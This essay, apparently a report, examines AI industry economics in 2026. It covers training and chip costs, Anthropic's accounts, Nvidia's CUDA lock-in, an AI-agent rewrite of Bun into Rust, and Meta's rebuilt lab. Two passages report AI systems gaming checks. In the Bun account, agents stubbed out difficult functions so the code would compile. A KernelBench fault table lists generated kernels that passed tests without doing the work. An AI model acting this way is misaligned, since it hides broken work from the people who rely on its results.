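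Training costs for leading models, however, have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues, according to research cited in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025). For chips, that forecast counts only the part of their value that training each model uses up. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such estimates usually leave out trial runs, as Korinek and Vipra point out, so developing a model costs considerably more than the final run.

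### Paying the fixed cost again

A railway company could use its track for decades, but an AI model may be its developer's top model for only a few months. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, OpenAI probably did not recover the cost of developing GPT-5 in the four months before a newer model replaced it. The model's gross profit in that time, before subtracting other expenses, was less than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch.

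Short model lives make size more important at any given moment. If both firms in the example must train three models a year to sell the same number of tokens, the large one pays $4 per million tokens and the small one $31. But they also reduce the advantage of past spending, because the leader has to pay for each new model just as a challenger does. Some of the earlier spending carries over. Epoch AI notes that research for GPT-5 probably helped with later models, and that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and investors.

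Chips also lose value quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used in leading models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year over 15 years, while spending on it grew by a factor of 3.09. The ratio implies that a dollar bought about a third more computing each year. If that trend holds, a company that waits three years pays 43 cents for computing that used to cost a dollar. A shortage can interrupt the trend, but companies that build early have to expect later builders to pay less for the same computing.

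Much of the current spending goes on short-lived equipment. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that about 75% of the company's capital spending went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

The LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* uses simple arithmetic to explain why developers lose money even when each sale is profitable. Suppose a developer charges customers twice what it costs to serve them. If half its computers serve customers, the revenue pays for those and for the other half, which it can use for research. Now suppose it will need three times as many computers next year, half of them for customers. To do research this year on as many computers as will serve customers next year, it needs one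 and a half times its current total for research alone. Its revenue doesn't cover that many, so it has to find money elsewhere for as long as it keeps growing at that rate.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Companies publish some of the relevant figures. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest spenders. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on a German investor site, gives the latest sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, in the Hindustan Times, summarises them.

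Other figures come from journalists or banks and are less certain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Bloomberg on Anthropic's most recent quarter. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of the company's commitments, some of which are conditional. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites Bank of America's forecast for 2027.

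| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies, July–September 2026 | Over $210 billion, up 84% in a year | Company results |
| Their plans for 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company guidance |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, latest quarter | $107.6 billion, including about $60 billion to large cloud companies | Company results |
| Anthropic's revenue, January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier | Company filing |
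| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs, same months | $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Press report |
| Anthropic's agreements for computing, chips and data centres over the next decade | Up to $807 billion | Press tally |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies in 2027 | Up to $1,163 billion | Bank forecast |

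Anthropic's sales have begun to cover its computing costs, which fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year. Between April and June the company made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is mostly an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can exchange for shares rose in value along with the company. But the money for its next models comes mainly from investors. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, far more than it has earned from customers, and still has $131 billion of it.

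### Booking chips, memory and power

Developers can't get computing power as soon as they have the money for it. The Indian Express explains that they have to reserve much of their capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. Korinek and Vipra count this delay among the advantages of the early leaders, who secured scarce computing, data and staff before others could.

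Anthropic has arranged for the chip designer Broadcom to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips between 2027 and 2031, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an article on an investment site. A gigawatt is roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. Suppliers that have committed that much capacity to Anthropic may have little left for a newcomer.

Even the richest buyers have to wait for data-centre capacity. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital items and leases between July and September, less than the $50 billion it had planned, because smaller cloud companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered. Memory is another bottleneck. AI processors need very fast memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. Hood expects higher memory and storage prices to add to Microsoft's spending in the first half of 2027, 聯合新聞網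 reports. Power can take the longest to arrange, because a large site may need new substations and transmission lines.

An early booking helps only while the shortage lasts, and Korinek and Vipra expect high returns on chips to draw in new capacity. If chips become plentiful, the company that booked early may be paying more than its rivals. Some bookings also commit the buyer to less than their headline value. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of its Colossus data centres. That comes to as much as $45 billion, but InterCapital notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time.

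Governments and residents can also block construction. Singapore halted approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting applications around Dublin in 2022. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected plans to bring a large data-centre site called Project Blue into the city, and the developers continued the project outside the city limits. Data centres have since become an issue in American elections. Mahoney's concept of reactive sequences describes this kind of backlash, which can slow the whole build-out. However, a pause on new grid connections may weaken competition, contrary to its supporters' aims, because it makes existing connections more valuable and protects the companies that hold them.

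### Will a few developers take the whole market?

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the internet platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those markets also began with fierce competition and heavy losses, until most companies gave up and the survivors collected monopoly profits. The platforms had large economies of scale, network effects, data feedback loops and customers who rarely switched. AI developers have the same economies of scale, plus economies of scope, since one model can check code and plan holidays. Network effects are much weaker in AI, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when others join. User data helps, but Korinek and Vipra do not think it is the main reason models improve.

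Korinek and Vipra's central argument is that the cost of keeping up with the best models limits how many developers a market can support. Suppose customers pay developers $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and keeping up costs each developer $15 billion a year. At most four developers can survive. If that cost doubles and the market doesn't grow, only two can. They expected both the costs and the market to grow, but could not say which would grow faster.

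Anthropic's accounts suggest that the market has been growing faster than the cost of keeping up. The company's half-yearly revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, while its computing costs grew less than fourfold. But one company's boom is weak evidence about the market as a whole, and Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% between the second and third quarters. Technology alone also doesn't determine the cost of keeping up, because developers may respond to a larger market by spending more on each model. The market could then grow without supporting more developers.

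Korinek and Vipra's own evidence of falling prices and short leads counts against an imminent monopoly, but it doesn't rule out a later one, since the platforms also went through years of fierce competition first. The wiki entry *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* cites their findings that prices barely covered running costs and that xAI, Elon Musk's company, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. xAI's success shows only that someone with Musk's resources could enter the market. By 2026 its owner, SpaceX, was renting out computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

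Concentration may also arise among the companies that supply developers. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Several developers could survive but still depend on a few cloud companies. Korinek and Vipra warn that such ties could let a cloud company deny computing power to its partner's rivals, though the ties could also lower prices by removing a layer of profit.

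Korinek and Vipra add one loop that platforms did not have. A developer can use its best model to help build the next, and so may pull further ahead each time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong this loop is. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without extra people or computers if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that a one-point gain has made it 9% more productive since coding agents arrived, though this figure appears to be rising. Below the 15% threshold, the model implies that a lead should shrink, because a more advanced lab improves more slowly than a less advanced one with the same resources. The leader can still stay ahead if it has more computers, and whether it does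 depends largely on what investors expect.

### How expectations help to fulfil themselves

Suppose two developers are equally good, but investors think the first will win. They give it $20 billion and its rival $5 billion. The first buys four times as much computing, trains a better model and wins more customers. The investors turn out to be right, but they might also have been right if they had backed the other developer. Arthur calls this mechanism adaptive expectations. Staff and business customers can add to the effect by choosing the developer they expect to win.

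A general belief that AI will grow brings in money for chips and buildings, which make better and cheaper services possible. Those services attract customers, which reinforces the belief. This loop can sustain the build-out as a whole without determining which developer leads.

Google, Broadcom and Anthropic, for example, have made commitments that depend on one another. Google invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic rents Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps to design and supplies. *Anthropic's S-1*, a June 2026 article from Augment, a site that trades in private-company shares, described a reported deal in which a separate company would borrow about $36 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect some of the lenders by supporting the chips' resale value. Nobody had publicly confirmed the deal at that point. Anthropic's orders give Google and Broadcom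 a reason to expand, and the larger supply lets Anthropic promise its own customers more. Google and Microsoft later signed up as anchor investors in Anthropic's listing, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*.

Critics call such arrangements circular financing. For example, a cloud company might buy $10 billion of shares in a developer, which then spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company would report $10 billion in sales and a gross profit of $4 billion, but it would have $6 billion less cash. In effect, it would have paid $6 billion for the shares. That may be a good investment, but the sales are not evidence that anyone else wants the computing. ynet reports that Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, but that total does not show how much came from companies in which Google holds shares.

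The arrangement depends on enough money coming in from outside the circle, and Anthropic receives a lot. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with it, and The Indian Express reports that customers who spent $100 one year earlier now spend about $900 on average. Some of these customers may be start-ups that also depend on investors' money, but Google's investment clearly doesn't account for all the demand. Still, every link in the circle depends on the same forecast. If Anthropic's sales fell short, Google could lose a large customer and part of the value of its stake in Anthropic at the same time.

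### If expectations turn

By autumn 2026 investors were becoming less confident. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report, describes rising borrowing costs and a worldwide sell-off of AI shares, and reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost over 12% of its market value on the first day of trading after its October results. But the companies had not cut back their spending plans. Alphabet still expected to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, and Fitzgerald attributes Microsoft's slightly lower forecast to late deliveries.

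The build-out is more vulnerable to a change in investor sentiment than it was when the largest companies could pay for it from their profits. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to about $9 billion in the third quarter. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend about $163 billion more than they take in during 2027. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion in bonds.

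Anthropic's ability to afford its computing commitments depends on how fast its revenue grows. Spread evenly over ten years, the $807 billion it has committed comes to about $81 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue annualizes to $67 billion. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $147 billion in annual revenue, a little over twice that rate. It would get there in just over two quarters at its third-quarter growth rate of 45%, or in four years at 5% a quarter. If revenue stopped growing, the agreements would cost more than the company's entire revenue, unless it could cancel or postpone some of them.

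An AI developer that cancels its rental of computers passes the problem to their owner, who is left with an unused data centre and possibly a loan to repay. Lenders would then charge more or refuse to lend, the owner would build less, and the chip maker would lose orders. The feedback loop that had supported the build-out would reverse, as happened with vinyl records.

The chips would still work after a crash, but would soon be worth much less. If Microsoft's current split is typical, about a quarter of the money goes into things that last, such as buildings, power equipment and land. A site with a grid connection could probably be sold even if its computers were obsolete. The debts would also remain, and lenders who had accepted chips as security could lose heavily.

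New developers might benefit from cheap second-hand computers, as internet companies did from the cables left after the telecoms crash of 2001. But the most likely buyers of the best sites are large companies with profits from other businesses, such as Alphabet and Microsoft. Falling expectations could therefore stop the build-out and still leave those companies with a larger share of the power connections that later developers would need.

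## Nvidia's CUDA: shared standards and the cost of switching

Most of the AI chips in these data centres come from Nvidia, and programmers use them through CUDA, software that the company has been developing for about twenty years. A graphics processor, or GPU, does thousands of small calculations at once, and CUDA lets programmers write the short programs, called kernels, that direct these calculations. It also includes ready-made code for common AI tasks, debugging tools, and software that lets thousands of chips train one model together, according to ifeng's *英伟达护城河告急：AI智能体要掀翻CUDA？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

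Few AI developers write kernels themselves. Most work in PyTorch, a free toolkit that began at Meta. When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices on an Nvidia chip, PyTorch calls a routine in one of Nvidia's libraries, and the routine runs a kernel tuned for that chip. Another company's chip can't run the same kernel, so it needs its own version of every routine the program calls, plus replacements for any kernels the developer wrote by hand.

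The result is a coordination effect. Developers write for the chips that most people have, and their work adds to the libraries, examples and bug fixes for those chips. The next buyer then chooses Nvidia because her software will run on it, which gives developers another reason to write for Nvidia. Companies have built millions of lines of code and many internal procedures around CUDA. According to Business Insider, internal Amazon documents described CUDA as a major obstacle to customers adopting Amazon's own AI chips. These documents are better evidence of the coordination effect than Nvidia's sales, because Amazon had good reason to find out why customers weren't buying its chips.

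### Is it the software or the chips?

Nvidia might also lead because its chips are faster, or because it can deliver more of them. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026) attributes Nvidia's power to both GPU performance and CUDA.

Nvidia's accounts don't show why customers pay its prices. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, which means it kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after production costs. Customers might pay such prices because they are locked in, because they want the fastest chip, or because they can't get another one.

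Nvidia's data-centre sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71% in a year, while those to all other customers grew by 195%. That is roughly what one would expect if CUDA mainly kept customers who can't afford to design their own chips from switching, though smaller cloud companies may have been expanding faster. The largest cloud companies still account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales, despite having alternatives. Some of that demand may also come from CUDA, since these companies rent many of the chips to customers whose software needs it.

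Nvidia has a separate advantage in supply. By October it had committed $390 billion to components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Even if every AI program ran equally well on every chip, competitors would still need memory and factory time that Nvidia had reserved. But demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, and customers who can't get enough of them have a reason to learn to use other chips.

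### Why large buyers can leave

Moving software to a new chip costs about the same whether a company runs it on a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. Suppose the move costs $50 million and cuts spending on chips by 20%. A company that spends $10 billion a year on chips saves $2 billion a year and recovers the cost in just over a week. A company that spends $10 million a year saves $2 million a year and takes 25 years to recover it. Large AI developers also run a few models at very high volume, so they have relatively little code to move, and they employ people who can move it.

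Google has gone furthest in offering an alternative to Nvidia. It began selling its own AI chips, called TPUs, to other companies in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?*, a Russian summary of a Motley Fool article. Oracle will offer them in its cloud from 2027. TorchTPU, Google's new open-source software, runs PyTorch programs on TPUs with few changes. Amazon has similar software for its Trainium chips and is also willing to sell them to other data-centre owners. Meta has worked with both companies to avoid relying on Nvidia. However, ServerNews cautions that PyTorch is optimised for Nvidia's hardware, so programs may not run as fast on TPUs.

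Revenue is a poor guide to market share because Google and Amazon keep many of their chips for their own data centres. Large contracts are more informative. Anthropic's agreement for 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips shows that a leading developer is willing to depend heavily on chips that don't use CUDA. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to use 6 gigawatts of chips over several years from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if the companies met certain targets. In effect, AMD is paying an early user to adopt its chips, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect.

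In China, politics has done more than prices to push companies away from CUDA. US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips there, and Nvidia leaves data-centre computing sales to China out of its forecast. ServerNews says that Chinese companies must either make their chips work with CUDA or abandon Nvidia's software. Export controls push many companies to switch at the same time, which solves much of the coordination problem for Chinese chip makers, though the controls don't make switching cheaper.

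Demand is also shifting from training models to running them (inference). Nvidia and Rebellions, a Korean chip company, disagree about whether this weakens CUDA's position, and each takes the view that favors its own products. Marshall Choy of Rebellions argues that buyers of chips for inference care less about peak performance and more about cost, so CUDA matters less in their choice. Nvidia replies that inference and AI agents increase the need for closely matched hardware and software.

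### Moving to a new chip with AI

If AI can do the conversion, smaller companies could leave too. In the example above, if the move cost $1 million instead of $50 million, the company that spends $10 million a year would recover that cost in six months.

Anthropic made the strongest claim of this kind in November 2026, when it told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had prepared an AMD chip for use in about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Such work normally takes six to twelve months, according to 聯合新聞網's *不只桃花劫...輝達CUDA護城河將失守？*. But the three days covered only prompt processing, in which a model reads its input, and only for one model. Anthropic also sells the AI that did the work and benefits if Nvidia believes Anthropic could switch to another supplier.

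A start-up called Infinity says its coding agents built CUDA-like software for another chip company in ten hours. Bing Xu, the founder of a different AI software company, points out that people still need to check and optimise code that AI writes. Nvidia also uses coding agents to develop and test CUDA, so its rivals have to catch up with software that is improving faster too.

### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

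*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives much more detail about a conversion between programming languages. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program runs. Sumner reports that AI agents converted 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days while he supervised them.

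Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust patterns. Agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of data in memory, because Rust requires programmers to make this explicit. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and another corrected them. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to about 64 agents worked at once.

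None of this code worked at first. Once Sumner had reorganised it, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Some agents overwrote one another's work. Others got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions. The agents then ran Bun's existing tests and fixed failures until every test passed on all six platforms.

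These tests were the main check on correctness. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks, and Sumner says nobody deleted or skipped any of them. The AI use before the new version replaced the old one would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks that without AI, the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year, during which they could not have improved anything else, so the team would have stayed with Zig. He writes that until recently, choosing a language was "a one-way decision for a project like Bun".

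Sumner's team later found and fixed 19 faults that the conversion had introduced and the tests had missed. One came from a check that looks nearly the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside this kind of check, but Rust removes the whole check from the finished product. The code inside included a necessary step, so the program worked in the developers' test version but failed for some users.

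Other people have confirmed parts of the account. In a test by Prisma, a company that uses Bun, the old version used more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed below about 120 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that Anthropic was distributing the new version.

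Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is less impressed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of new code. He also argues that the team could have made Bun smaller and faster without leaving Zig. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner, but his objection about the tests is sound. Passing them shows only that the two versions behave alike in the situations the tests cover, and most serious surprises happen in situations they don't cover.

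Bun was also an unusually favourable case. Sumner knew the original code thoroughly, had an extensive test suite and used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and has reason to publish a success but not a failed attempt. The $165,000 excludes his time and later work, including 11 rounds of security review. One success under these conditions shows that such a conversion is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often others would succeed or what they would pay.

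Moving to another chip is harder than Bun's move to Rust in one respect. Bun's users would have accepted a Rust version that merely matched the old version's speed on the same processors. A kernel for a new chip has to suit different hardware, and if it is correct but slow, it may wipe out the savings from a cheaper chip.

### Can AI write fast kernels?

KernelBench measures the speed and correctness of kernels that models write for 250 problems, with the aim of beating PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models five attempts at each problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved at least 96% of the problems at every difficulty level. Its kernels ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average under the usual rules. Under stricter rules, they ran at only 0.88 times PyTorch's speed and beat it on about half of the problems.

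In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.6 on 56 simpler problems. It wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of them, and the researchers' independent check found that 22 were faster than the existing code. The best open-weight model they tested, which anyone can download, solved 30.4%.

The usual and stricter results differ because the benchmark has faults. *Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write kernels, also reports these faults.

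| Fault | What it allowed | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch ran without a common speed setting | Ordinary kernels looked much faster than the code developers actually use | Zhang and colleagues |
| Every test input was a positive number | A kernel that should have set negative numbers to zero just returned its input, for an apparent 374-fold speedup | Zhang and colleagues |
| The allowed error was larger than some correct answers | A kernel that filled in 0.3% of its output passed, with an apparent 283-fold speedup | Agarwal and colleagues |
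| The kernel received memory that still held the correct answer | A kernel that calculated only part of the result passed | *Kevin* |

Even real speedups may hardly matter for language models. If an operation takes up a share s of the running time and becomes σ times as fast, the whole program saves

s × (1 − 1/σ)

of its time. In a 70-billion-parameter model, Agarwal and colleagues found that new kernels could plausibly improve operations making up only 8.9% of the running time. Making all of these 1.235 times as fast, the median of the verified speedups, would save 1.7%. Since most attempts produced no speedup, the researchers expect a gain of roughly 1% for language models. Nearly all the remaining time goes on operations for which highly tuned code already exists.

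All these tests ran on Nvidia's chips, so they don't measure how well AI moves software to other chips. On a newer chip, the existing code may be poor, and even a mediocre kernel could be an improvement. But the heavily tuned operations that take up most of the computing time would also need fast versions for that chip, and the tests suggest that AI writes correct code more reliably than fast code. Still, a buyer may not need a chip that matches Nvidia's speed. If a rival chip costs 30% less for the same nominal computing power and its software runs at 88% of the speed, the buyer would still pay about 20% less for chips to do the same work.

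### What cheaper conversion leaves in place

Conversion weakens the loop by making one group's work useful to another. Suppose users of each chip could use 80% of what users of the other had built. In Arthur's model, a given lead would matter only a fifth as much, and the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 20 users to 100, though a leader already more than 100 users ahead would keep winning.

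CUDA's users share more than code. Nvidia gives university researchers free GPUs and training, so companies can hire people who already know how to use its chips, as 聯合新聞網 notes. Nvidia has also tied the software that lets chips exchange data to its own networking equipment, and converting a program to run on other chips doesn't replace the cables and switches. AI agents may reduce the need for specialists, but someone still has to recognise when a fault is in the chip rather than the program.

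Trust also takes time to build. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, and a rare fault can waste much of that work. CUDA's users have been finding and reporting such faults for years. A new set of kernels could pass every test in three days and still lack that record. A cautious buyer might reasonably wait for others to use it first, but if most buyers wait, few will find the faults.

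Conversion can also create new dependence. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI writes more software, control over the means of producing it becomes strategically important. A company that relied on one developer's AI agents to leave Nvidia might then need the same agents to maintain the converted software.

### A standard that lets suppliers compete

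A shared standard doesn't have to protect one supplier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools such as calendars and databases. The tool's owner runs a small program that lists what the tool can do and what information it needs. An AI application passes this list to its model, sends the model's requests to the tool and returns the results. The tool works the same way whichever model makes the request.

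Without a common standard, connecting 5 AI applications to 40 tools could take 200 connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 45. MCP becomes more useful to application developers as more tools support it, and vice versa. OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP in 2025, and Anthropic later transferred it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

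MCP could therefore last for the same reason as Stephenson's railway gauge, even if somebody designs something better. But any AI developer can build models that use MCP, just as any manufacturer can build trains for a standard gauge. The main difference from CUDA is that no single AI developer controls MCP, whereas Nvidia owns CUDA and decides which chips it supports.

A company that changes models still has to test its systems again, because the new model may choose different tools or respond differently to an error. A large developer could also add features to MCP that only its own products support, and if enough tools came to depend on those features, the loop would favour that developer. AI may weaken MCP, because a common standard saves less effort when an agent can write a custom connector in minutes. But companies would still have to check that each custom connector was secure, which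 is a reason to use one that many others have already examined.

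## Meta's rebuilt AI laboratory: know-how carried by people

A company can buy Nvidia's chips and read every published paper on language models, and still train a poor one. Part of a leading laboratory's know-how is in its researchers' heads. They can tell a training run that is failing from one that only looks strange, and they remember which published techniques stopped working at a larger scale. Arthur would call this a learning effect, since people acquire these skills by doing the work. Unlike Google's click data or Nvidia's software libraries, this know-how can leave with researchers who join a competitor.

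### What documents leave out

Sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can. It therefore can't be stored and copied in documents or computer files, as explicit knowledge can. People mostly learn it by working alongside someone who has it.

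*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, drawing on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and the recollections of their designers. A country that has only the documents must work out for itself much of what earlier designers knew. If all design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". A later programme could still use the physics and the documents, but it would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

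Other evidence limits this argument. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory in California ran in the 1960s. The laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified sources, and they did. However, it did not ask them to build the bomb, and tacit knowledge may matter most at that stage.

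A decision can also persist because people lose the skills needed to reverse it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one factor that makes disarmament hard to reverse. The longer people go without practising those skills, the harder it is to return to the abandoned option.

AI researchers can rediscover a lost or secret method much faster than weapons designers can, because they can run many small experiments a day. But experiments cost money. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Someone who already knows the results of those experiments can save a new employer some of that expense.

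### From Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. The models lagged behind those of American, French and Chinese rivals, and Fortune (2026) calls the episode a "fiasco". Meta had also publicised a high ranking earned by a version it had not released.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by replacing much of the team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg then recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often in person, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026). CNA's *Meta unveils first AI model from superintelligence team* reports that Meta offered some engineers pay packages of hundreds of millions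 of dollars. Yann LeCun left Meta after leading its AI research for 12 years.

The new unit spent nine months rebuilding Meta's model-training software from the ground up. It released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta kept the model's weights private, though it had released Llama's.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines about ten benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. It changes the tests often, so scores are comparable only within one version. Muse Spark scored 52 in April but 43 on the version in use in July. For each month, the table compares Meta with the leader on the same version. The April figures come from *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The July and September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the October figures come from Hindustan Times'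 *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

| 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leader and its score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 57 | 5 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 5 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |

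Meta clearly went from far behind to close behind, but how close depends on the tests. In October the smaller Muse Wonder scored 52, six points below Opus 5.5. In November it scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), while Opus 5.5 scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). If both November scores come from the same version of the index, as seems likely, the gap between the two models more than doubled because the tests changed. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already dropped a science test that the best models had mastered, added simulated office projects and given more weight to private questions, which developers can't train for.

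### Did the know-how come with the people?

Meta had a competitive model within a year of the hiring, which is consistent with the new staff having brought know-how with them. Computing power alone is a poor explanation of what changed, because Meta already had a great deal of it when it made Llama 4. A few hires can also bring much of a laboratory's knowledge. If each knows a third of its unpublished methods, independently of what the others know, three of them together know about 70%. Their old employer still has those methods, so hiring spreads knowledge more than it moves it.

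Meta admitted that Muse Spark lagged in coding and long autonomous tasks, where rivals had been building products for some time. The model did best in health, where it beat every rival model on HealthBench Hard, a difficult medical benchmark, with 42.8%. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta had enlisted more than 1,000 physicians to help prepare the training data. Meta could buy that expertise without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

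But this sequence doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the hires, because other things changed at the same time. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, and few companies could have given the same researchers as much computing power. The new team also had a new manager, new software and the chief executive's attention. Llama 4 was also an easy model to beat. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Maverick, the larger version of Llama 4, a score of 18 at release, but Maverick, unlike Muse Spark, did not reason before answering. By 2026 every leading developer had models that did this, so part of the jump from 18 to 52 came from a technique that was no longer secret.

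A laboratory that caught up without hiring from the leaders would be a better test. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 60 in September, one point below Muse Spark 1.3. At least six developers had a model above 50 by mid-July, according to figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) and its earlier article on Muse Spark 1.1. Hiring may well have been the quickest route for Meta, but it was evidently not the only one. Published methods offer another.

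### Why researchers gather, and why they leave

Suppose a researcher's ideas make a laboratory's computers 1% more productive. Those ideas are worth $100 million a year to a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on computing, but only $1 million to one that spends $100 million. The larger laboratory can therefore outbid the smaller one for her, and she may prefer it anyway because she can test bigger ideas there and learn from better colleagues. If she helps it earn more, it can buy more computers and make its next offer even larger. This loop concentrates talent and helps explain the size of Meta's pay packages.

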